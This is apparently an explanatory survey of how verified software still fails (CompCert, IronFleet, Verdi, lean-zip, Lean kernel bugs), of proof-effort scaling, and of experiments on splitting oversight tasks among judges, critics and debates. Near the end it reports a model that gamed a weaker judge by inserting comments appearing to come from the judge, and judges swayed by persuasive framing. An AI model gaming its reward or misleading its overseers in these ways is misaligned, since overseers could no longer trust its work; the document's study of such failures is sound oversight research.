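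The team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were all outside the proved part. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. The team had tuned Csmith to test the middle of a compiler, where most optimization happens. They found bugs there in every other compiler, but Leroy had proved that part of CompCert correct.

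Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a machine-checked proof shows that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The team spent more than eight months reading code and specifications, simulating unreliable networks and disks, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols (the rules by which the servers coordinate), although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems.

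In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé worked through everything a CompCert user has to trust and examined bugs that developers had already fixed in the official releases and in two variants.

A more recent search covered lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents built and proved in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan explains how a Claude agent tested it. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 automated testers in parallel, which tried about 105.8 million inputs.

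| What they searched | Effort | Faults outside the proved part | Faults inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, with random programs | About six years of processor time | 6 in the front end, 2 from a gap in the description of PowerPC assembly | None |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | More than eight months | 11 in surrounding code, 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools | None |
| CompCert's trusted base | Not stated | 2 in the front end, a few in models of processors, most in the final stage | None |
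| lean-zip | About 19 hours | 1 in the archive parser, 1 in Lean's runtime | None |

Csmith also made CompCert crash a handful of times, but the theorem covers only successful compilations.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the empty last column to redundancy. A proved part can break its guarantee only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, whereas unproved code can fail because of a single mistake.

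### Code around the proved part

The first wrong-code bug that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert involved this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

A function that checks whether −1 is smaller than `1 && x` should always return 1, because `1 && x` is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0, which is the result if the numbers are compared as unsigned, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which translates the source text into the first language that the proof covers. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover such number conversions.

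Monniaux and Boulmé found that most later bugs were at the opposite end of the compiler. CompCert's proof stops at a data structure that lists instructions, and unproved code then expands some of them and prints them all as text. In one bug, this code printed the operands of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. The printing code is tedious to write because it treats each instruction separately, and nobody had tested all the cases systematically.

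Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert bugs caused by the tool that turns Rocq definitions into a runnable program, or by the axioms that connect proved code to unproved code, although they think academics give both a lot of attention. They recommend ordinary software testing for the compiler's final stage, and checks that its description of each processor matches the real processor.

In lean-zip, a main theorem states that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

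decompress(compress(d)) = d.

The module that reads an archive's header had no theorems. When a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the file's actual size.

### Specifications that were wrong or too weak

IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. A bank's server running the changed program could move £10 twice if the network delivered a single transfer request twice.

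IronFleet's developers did not consider it a bug that a request could be carried out twice. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server, and they understood linearizability to allow this. They already knew that the specification did not rule it out, and they added a comment saying so. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most applications expect the stronger guarantee that no request is carried out twice, and that they themselves had not noticed the gap at first. A verifier cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides want different theorems proved.

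The team also built a tool to look for gaps like this without relying on a careful reader. It makes random changes that disable parts of the program, then runs the verifier. If a changed program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled part did. In three of IronFleet's functions, the tool found changes that switched off duplicate detection and still passed, after an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts respectively.

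A wrong specification can also be harmless until somebody relies on it. Some of CompCert's assembly instructions stand for short sequences of real ones, and its specification lists the registers that each sequence overwrites. Monniaux and Boulmé report that several of these lists were incomplete. No compiled program seems to have gone wrong, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that did keep data there and proved it correct, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code, because the proof assumed the lists were correct.

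### Wrong assumptions about the environment

Verdi's servers write each operation to a log on disk so that they can recover after a crash. The recovery code could not handle an incomplete entry, so a server that failed while writing to the log could crash again every time it tried to restart. Of the 11 faults in the code around the proved parts, three (including this one) involved disks, five involved communication, and three involved limits on memory or message size.

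One of the memory faults came closest to the proved code. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server runs a function that lists the entries it has missed. Rocq had generated this function from verified code, and it computed the right list. But each missing entry used a little more of the memory set aside for function calls. With more than 500,000 entries missing, the server running the function ran out of this memory and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault in the proved code's surroundings because the proof made no claim about memory. CompCert's 2009 proof similarly assumed unlimited memory.

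Gopinathan's more serious discovery was another memory fault, this time in the C++ runtime that compiled Lean programs rely on, which nobody has proved correct. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime could reserve a tiny one instead, and the program would then write past the end. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so other programs with complete proofs were also exposed to it. The two seL4 faults of July 2026 were of this kind too.

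### Verification tools that accepted too much

IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier on each file and read its report. If the prover crashed, the verifier added a second message, but the build tool stopped reading after the first. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false. A packaging mistake in IronFleet's distribution caused such a crash. The three tool faults in the study by Fonseca and colleagues were all in scripts, packaging or error handling, rather than in the code that reasons about proofs. As a safeguard, they suggest running a program that ought to fail and checking that the tools reject it.

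Faults in proof kernels are rarer but more fundamental, because they can let the kernel accept a false theorem. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, but they thought CompCert's developers were very unlikely to accidentally prove something false through such a bug without noticing. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a checker for Lean, explains that ordinary tests tend to miss these faults because the faults usually occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong.

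In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several faults in Lean within weeks. The 22 July release notes of Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with the first. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. The disproof had no placeholders, but the kernel accepted it only because it had failed to check part of a definition. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

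The 10 August release notes of Lean (2026) list five definite soundness faults, including these two. Two of the five could affect people who used the recommended tool, comparator, without a second kernel. A release on 21 August covered the three faults that OpenAI reported. One of Lean's developers suspects that the faults surfaced together because strong enough models had become available, and they could have gone unnoticed for longer if nobody had used such models to search. The cluster does not mean that Lean had become less reliable.

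### What a second checker adds

How much protection a second checker gives depends on how different it is from the official kernel. Nanoda, which Anthropic's team ran on the Fermat proof, is an independent program. The checker from *Lean4Lean* is written in Lean, but its handling of some definitions is a translation of the official kernel's. The postmortem and the 21 August release notes of Lean (2026) describe how these checkers fared:

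| Fault that affected the official kernel | Nanoda | The *Lean4Lean* checker |
|---|---|---|
| A missing check on definitions | Made the check, but older versions had a different fault | Had the same fault |
| Stored results that depended on the order of earlier questions | Rejected the false proofs | Not stated |
| A mistake in deciding what counts as a proposition | Accepted the false proof too | Probably not affected |
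| A memory fault in Lean's runtime | Not affected | Not stated |

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because that version had an unrelated fault. An up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof. Users who need protection from dishonest proofs therefore have to keep both kernels up to date.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which they attribute to the variety of internal languages that compilers use. But kernels for one proof assistant have to follow the same detailed rules, so their developers have more opportunities to make the same mistake, even without copying each other's code.

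Besides fixing the individual faults, Lean's developers made the kernel recheck some of the rules it generates and limited the size of the numbers it will handle. They now require a newer version of an arithmetic library whose older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. They have also promised to invest in more independent kernels, according to Lean's July notes.

### What these searches cannot show

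Testing can reveal only the kinds of fault that the tests cover. The version of Csmith used in the study did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so six years of processor time spent on testing provided no evidence about how CompCert handles them.

The lean-zip tests looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without a correctness theorem, so finding none says little about the theorem. The number of tests is also less reassuring than it seems. If the 105.8 million inputs had been independent random samples, finding no failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about

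3 / 105.8 million ≈ 1 in 35 million.

An attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that works.

The samples are also small, covering one compiler, three research prototypes and one compression library. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing their counts for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones were much larger and had far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would measure which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. None of these studies attempted that comparison, but they support the narrower claim that proof worked well where people applied it.

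### Boundaries that nobody had to check

Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 faults mostly where proved and unproved components meet. This interface code is typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what users have to trust. The finding partly reflects where they looked, since they excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. The proofs also imply that any remaining faults should be outside the proved part. But the kinds of fault are still informative, because many were mismatches between two components that each made sense separately. For example, Verdi's proved code needed complete messages, but the network was allowed to deliver them in parts.

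The people writing a proof in these projects relied on a description of the surrounding code. A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether such a description is true, and nobody had the job of checking that it matched the code. In CompCert, one file lists the registers an instruction overwrites and another contains the code that overwrites them, so developers have to remember to change both.

A supervisor who splits work among AI systems would face the same problem if each worker had to show only that its own piece was correct. Someone also has to check that the pieces agree. An unchecked boundary between pieces would be an obvious target for a dishonest worker, but the faults in the studies were honest mistakes, so the studies cannot show how often a dishonest worker would exploit one.

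Fonseca and colleagues made checking the boundary a separate task by writing tests for what the proved code expects of its surroundings. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 faults, but they designed it after finding those faults, so it may do worse on new ones. People can also make the boundary smaller. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems, and the team found no faults in the code around its proved part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes engineers who compile safety software for nuclear plants with CompCert and strictly avoid the extensions that its proof does not cover.

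## How proof effort grows and how well it was predicted

A scheme that splits tasks needs a way to estimate how large each piece will be. In Ought's thought experiment, every assistant has 15 minutes, so an assistant who receives three hours of work will fail or cut corners. Length on paper was a poor guide to effort in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, where a step of fewer than ten lines took over a year. The data are better for software because members of the seL4 team studied their own proofs statistically.

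### Code, proof and working time

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) summarizes three of these studies. Most of the results are reported as R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 when the fit accounts for none of the variation.

One team tested whether function points could predict the amount of code in seL4. Function points are a standard measure of a program's size that people can calculate from its requirements before anyone writes code. The team calculated them from seL4's user manual and found that they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the length of the C code behind each system call. The length of the formal specification was a much better predictor, but it can't be measured until someone has written the specification.

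Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for Proof Engineering*, compared lines of proof with the time people spent writing them. Across six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications, effort rose in proportion to length, with an R² of 0.914. The R² was 0.93 for 24 contributions by individuals, who reported their own hours. But the two fitted lines had quite different slopes, so a project manager could not use one to predict the other. People also know the length of a proof only once they have finished it.

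### Why larger statements need much longer proofs

A useful predictor of proof effort has to be available before the proof is written. Code length is available by then, but it is a poor guide to what people want to prove. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose the theorem requires only that the result has the right length and is in increasing order. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number to come from the original list rules this out, but a function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete statement also has to require that each number appears as often as before. The statement and its proof get longer with these requirements, even though the code stays the same.

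In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured the sizes of statements and proofs across 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof from six Isabelle projects. The size of a statement was the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those definitions use. The size of a proof was its own length plus the length of every other proof in the same project that it depends on.

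They found that proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the fitted curves. For the seL4 invariants, a statement of size x needs about

0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4

lines of proof. For the main theorem, where x = 949, this gives about 35,000 lines, and the real proof has 32,214. Halving x gives about 7,800 lines, which is less than a quarter as many. The likely reason is that every one of seL4's operations had to preserve every invariant, so the combinations multiplied. Matichuk estimated that a program of 100,000 lines, about ten times as long as seL4, would need tens of millions of lines of proof.

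The strength of the relationship varied between projects:

| Project | Size of the main statement | Lines of proof | R² with raw sizes | R² with idealised sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 949 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4 refinement | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4 access control | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4 information flow | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
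| JinjaThreads, a dialect of Java | 453 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| A solver for logic problems | 57 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

The idealised size, which the second column also uses, leaves out definitions that the statement mentions but the proof doesn't need. This made a large difference for information flow, where many lemmas mentioned seL4's whole abstract specification but stated something much more general. However, software can calculate the idealised size only from a finished proof. Klein and colleagues think an experienced proof engineer could approximate it beforehand by leaving out obviously irrelevant definitions, but these studies did not test how well people can do this.

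The curves also differ from one project to another, so someone starting a new project would not know which one to use. The logic solver's main statement is about a nineteenth the size of the access control project's, yet its proof is more than twice as long.

Mathematics fits the pattern less well. Klein and colleagues cite a later study of the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, in which the squared relationship held with an R² above 0.7 for only about 50 of some 200 entries. Software verification was the most common subject among the closest fits. No formula based on the size of a statement could work everywhere, because some short statements, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, have very long proofs. Klein and colleagues regard a model that predicts effort in advance as an open problem.

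### A toy calculation

If cost grows with the square of size, splitting a statement should save work. This toy example uses invented numbers and assumes that a statement of size S costs exactly S² units to prove:

- One statement of size 100 costs 100² = 10,000 units.
- Ten statements of size 10 cost 10 × 10² = 1,000 units.
- Ten statements of size 30 cost 10 × 30² = 9,000 units.

The statements have size 30 when the pieces share context, because each has 10 definitions of its own and must repeat 20 that belong to other pieces. This repetition removes nearly all of the saving, and somebody still has to prove that the ten pieces together imply the original statement.

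Splitting more finely can then make things worse. Twenty pieces, each with 5 definitions of its own and 20 repeated ones, cost 20 × 25² = 12,500 units, more than the undivided statement. In general, k pieces that each repeat c definitions cost

k(S/k + c)²,

which is lowest when k = S/c. Here that means five pieces, at a cost of 8,000 units.

The post on microkerneldude makes a similar argument and warns about shared context and the effort of combining the pieces. It jokingly describes a microkernel as what is left after all the easy parts have been pulled out. According to the post, splitting probably wouldn't make seL4 much easier to verify, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

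### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

The study of 15,018 lemmas cannot show that splitting a proof shortens it, because people had already split all the proofs in the study. The seL4 refinement proof, for example, has 67,856 lines divided among thousands of lemmas, and nobody knows how long it would have been without them.

Another difficulty is that the study counts a lemma's proof lines again for every lemma that relies on it. In an example from Matichuk, a lemma with a three-line proof has a proof size of 14 because it relies on another lemma that takes 11 lines. The curve therefore describes how the total grows as people prove more ambitious statements, not how many lines separate pieces would take. The overlap also means that the 15,018 lemmas provide much less evidence than 15,018 independent proofs would.

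Lemmas with small statements may also be easier to prove for other reasons, such as concerning simpler parts of the program. In a fair test, similar teams would prove the same theorem, some with coarse divisions and others with fine ones. Leroy came closer to such a test when he separated two passes of CompCert that he had first tried to combine, and found the proofs easier. But that was one person's experience, and he understood the problem better on his second attempt.

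### The agents' estimates in the Fermat run

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem estimated how long many pieces would take. Anthropic's timeline includes several cases in which the estimate was badly wrong:

| Piece | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem | "1–3 weeks", on the morning of Day 5 | The agents finished it at about 9:40 that evening |
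| A step towards the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | "weeks", at noon on Day 10 | An agent finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes |
| A lemma about a broad class of elliptic curves | "days" | On Day 4 an agent saw that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project rated at months |
| A statement that certain coefficients are integral | A "medium-large wall" | A reviewer saw that it followed in a few lines from two proved lemmas and some recent work |

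The Langlands–Tunnell step went quickly mainly because a proof the agent had written two days earlier already contained the necessary mathematics "in disguise". The lemma rated at "days" had the opposite problem, because it depended on a result that its author had overlooked. The agent that noticed this found a shortcut for the Frey curve, but the lemma also covered many other curves. Both estimates were wrong because of the other results each piece needed, which its statement does not list.

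The agents may have overestimated some of the work simply because they were thinking of how long mathematicians would take. If so, dividing every estimate by the same number would help. It would not have helped with the lemma, because the agents had ranked it as far easier than a theorem that its proof required.

The published excerpts favour notable moments, so surprising outcomes are probably overrepresented. They include large overestimates and large underestimates of effort, but don't show how often either occurred. The run could tolerate such errors because an agent that found a statement too hard could split it again. A scheme that gives every worker a fixed amount of time would need a similar option.

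### Proofs for 123 libraries

In his December 2025 blog post *Prediction*, Kleppmann expected AI to make it much cheaper to prove software correct. He argued that language models are especially well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in work with the formal methods specialist Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some of the library's functions.

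The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

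Anthropic names 15 authors. If each library had taken one person-year, a small fraction of what seL4 took, the project would have taken all 15 of them about eight years.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average about 1.5 million lines per library, nearly nine times the length of seL4's original proof. Lines of proof are therefore no longer a good measure of human effort, since the relationship that Staples and colleagues found was for proofs people wrote by hand. The tens of millions of lines that Matichuk forecast for a large program also look more feasible. But the 180 million lines do not show how proof size grows within one large system, because they cover separate libraries and nobody had to prove that the libraries work together.

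The properties proved for the libraries are also much narrower than seL4's. A sorting function that always returned an empty list could pass, because it would never crash. The seL4 proof requires the kernel to handle every request as its specification describes, and later seL4 proofs establish integrity and confidentiality. The library proofs don't cover functions that the entry points don't reach, or programs that use a library in some other way or run several threads at once. Their one advantage is that they apply directly to the compiled program, while seL4's original proof stopped at the C code. They still rely on a model of RISC-V processors and Linux.

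"Does not crash" means much the same for every library, but the correct output differs. To prove that all 123 libraries produce correct results, someone would need to write a separate specification for each, and people would have to check that each specification describes what the library should do.

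## Experiments that split tasks without a proof checker

Most of the work people want from AI has no formal specification, so somebody has to judge the pieces of a split task in ordinary language. Researchers first split such tasks among people, then among language models. More recently they have tested whether a weaker judge does better with a shorter checklist, or with a second model that points out mistakes.

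### People and early language models

Ought began by asking groups of people to solve problems in pieces. In relay programming, each person worked briefly on a problem and then passed it to somebody who had not seen it. The groups found the mathematical problems hard, but an observer could not tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software. The trial therefore provided little evidence about whether such problems can be split.

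After splitting up the work of producing an answer, Ought tried splitting up the work of evaluating one. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review then saw only one step of the argument. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

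Judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only 1 of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. The researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 55% with another mark they tried. Calling every claim false would have been correct 51% of the time. Accuracy was 65% with arguments that had quotations but no subclaims, so the experiment is not good evidence that splitting arguments into subclaims helped.

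Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried splitting on a larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of summaries until only one remained. The people who trained the model compared each summary only with its immediate source, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they didn't need to read the book. Collecting examples from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

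For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's. GPT-3 could not take in a whole book at once, so the study could not compare splitting the task with summarizing a book in one attempt.

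*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) did include such a comparison. The researchers used a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to answer questions about research papers. They started with a two-step program that picked the most relevant paragraph and then answered from it. A developer compared the answers with correct ones, found the step that had failed, and split or improved it.

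| Question | Two-step program | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 71% correct | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

With the paper in a single prompt, the model scored 69% on the first question and 30% on the second. Splitting helped mainly because the model made poor use of long texts. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the first question but only 10% on the second, so the first question barely needed a language model. Extra steps could also reduce accuracy, as when the developers added a step to remove irrelevant paragraphs and one version fell from 61% to 54% on the treatment question.

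### Shorter checklists for the judge

Current models can read much longer texts, but a judge can still have too many decisions to make at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) asked Claude models to grade work against long lists of criteria and compared the grades with those of human experts. In one condition, a single call to the model graded the whole list. In another, a single call had as large a computing budget as a whole panel. In a third, they divided the list among several calls.

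The results below are for agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Work to grade | Judge | One call | One call, full budget | Divided list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to replicate AI research, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Reports of clinical trials, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

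Because the budgets matched, the gain came from dividing the decisions rather than from extra computing. Dividing them could also make up for a weaker judge. On the replication task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the list in parts, agreed with the experts more than the stronger Opus 4.6 did when given the whole list in one ordinary call.

Dividing the list did not help judges that could already handle the whole list. Stronger models gained nothing on the clinical questions, and a single call could check 64 separate software patches without losing accuracy, because each patch needed only a direct reading. Very small pieces could be worse than medium ones. In one comparison, groups of 32 criteria scored 0.86 and single criteria scored 0.73. Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting individual criteria into smaller checks, which usually made no difference or lowered accuracy.

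The researchers in this experiment divided the questions but gave each call all of the work it was grading, whereas Ought's judges and the book-summarizing model received only fragments. The success of the divided lists is therefore not evidence that a judge can manage without context.

An overloaded judge was also easy to mislead, because it left many criteria unchecked and relied on how the author presented the work. When the researchers picked the most effective of eight favourable presentations, Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of the unmet criteria in one submission, up from 8%. With a divided list, it accepted 4%. Dividing the list gave much less protection against an author who argued persuasively for each criterion. On the legal documents, the judge then accepted 51% of unmet criteria, or 40% with a divided list. Adding a model that argued the opposite side cut this to 16%. However, when the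 author could keep revising the arguments, the opposing model also made the judge reject 24% to 31% of the criteria that the work met.

### A second model to find mistakes

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In a simpler version, one model proposes an answer and another criticizes it. Both can reduce the checking a judge has to do, because one model points out the doubtful part of the other's answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes the same argument for critiques of critiques, which can settle a question without anyone solving every subproblem.

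The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because some consultants were arguing for wrong answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic on programming and logic problems in which a judge had to decide whether a stronger model's solution was correct. The third column shows the change, in percentage points, in a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict in a debate had worked through the problem themselves.

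| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written. With only five pairs, these two explanations are hard to separate from each other or from general ability. Where debate helped, the whole gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing in any pair.

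Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval in other ways, such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Training a critic alongside it largely prevented this. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

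(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which was the more useful result. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length. They also tried having the solver answer in short numbered steps, with no critic. This did worse than the ordinary format, perhaps because the solver focused on the formatting instead of the mathematics.

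In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others showed no significant change.

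The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two advisers settle their differences step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this procedure raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### Context lost between pieces

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but GPT-3 was given the passage without the rest of the chapter and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages, but these cannot help with a mystery novel, where the importance of a detail may become clear only 200 pages later.

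Ought's judges had the same difficulty. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called the characters "kids" and "brats". One of them was a college graduate, according to another part of the review. The expert arguing against the claim could use only short quotations, but the evidence about the characters' ages was spread through the review.

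A proof checker will catch lost context if a proof depends on it, as with the missing assumption in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, but not lost context about what people meant. If one worker defined "hand" as a dance and another as a marriage, Lean would reject a proof that used the two interchangeably. But if everyone wrongly used the marriage definition, all the proofs could pass, just as agents proved many lemmas about a wrongly defined Bender–Knuth involution.

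### Errors passed upward

Raters scored the whole-book summaries well below the summaries at any single level. The people training the model compared each summary with the ones beneath it, so a higher summary could repeat a mistake from a lower one and still be rated well. Training on the upper levels as well did not improve the final summaries.

Reppert and colleagues could trace such errors to the step that caused them. The two-step program wrongly reported 51 times that a paper did not mention whether participants kept to their treatment. Each time, the first step had picked a paragraph without the answer, and the second step had answered correctly from what it was given. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%.

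A proof checker stops this kind of error almost completely. Without one, even very reliable reviewers would not be enough for a large proof. Suppose that each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat formalization had a 99.99% chance of being true, and that mistakes were independent. The chance that all of them were true would be

0.9999²⁹⁵¹¹ ≈ 5%.

A book summary can survive a few mistakes, but one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it.

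Combining the pieces can also introduce an error, even when every piece is right. Reppert and colleagues cite research which found that when a language model had answered all of a question's sub-questions correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Lean's kernel checks the combining step as well as the pieces.

### A poor split that no piece reveals

Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Raters could judge every chapter summary excellent, and the top-level summary would still miss the main theme. Ought found a similar problem with film reviews whose praise came through only in the overall effect of a long paragraph. No short quotation conveyed much of that praise, so judges rejected some true claims.

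The seL4 team could handle properties that spanned the whole kernel because they had written each one down as an invariant. Similarly, someone could ask every summarizer to look for resentment, but only if they already knew it was a theme.

A proof checker gives partial protection against bad splits. It doesn't detect a bad split when people choose it, but a split that cannot work leaves a gap, like the placeholder that nobody could fill in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and the theorem doesn't count as proved until someone deals with that gap. Summaries have no equivalent check, so one can go out with its theme missing. Formal projects lose this protection when the top statement leaves something out, as IronFleet's specification did with duplicate requests.

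### Judges who cannot tell good pieces from bad

One false claim in Ought's experiments was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap even though they could see both the claim and the subclaims. Failure to notice missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims that Ought examined. The opposing expert could not help much, because missing evidence is hard to show with a quotation.

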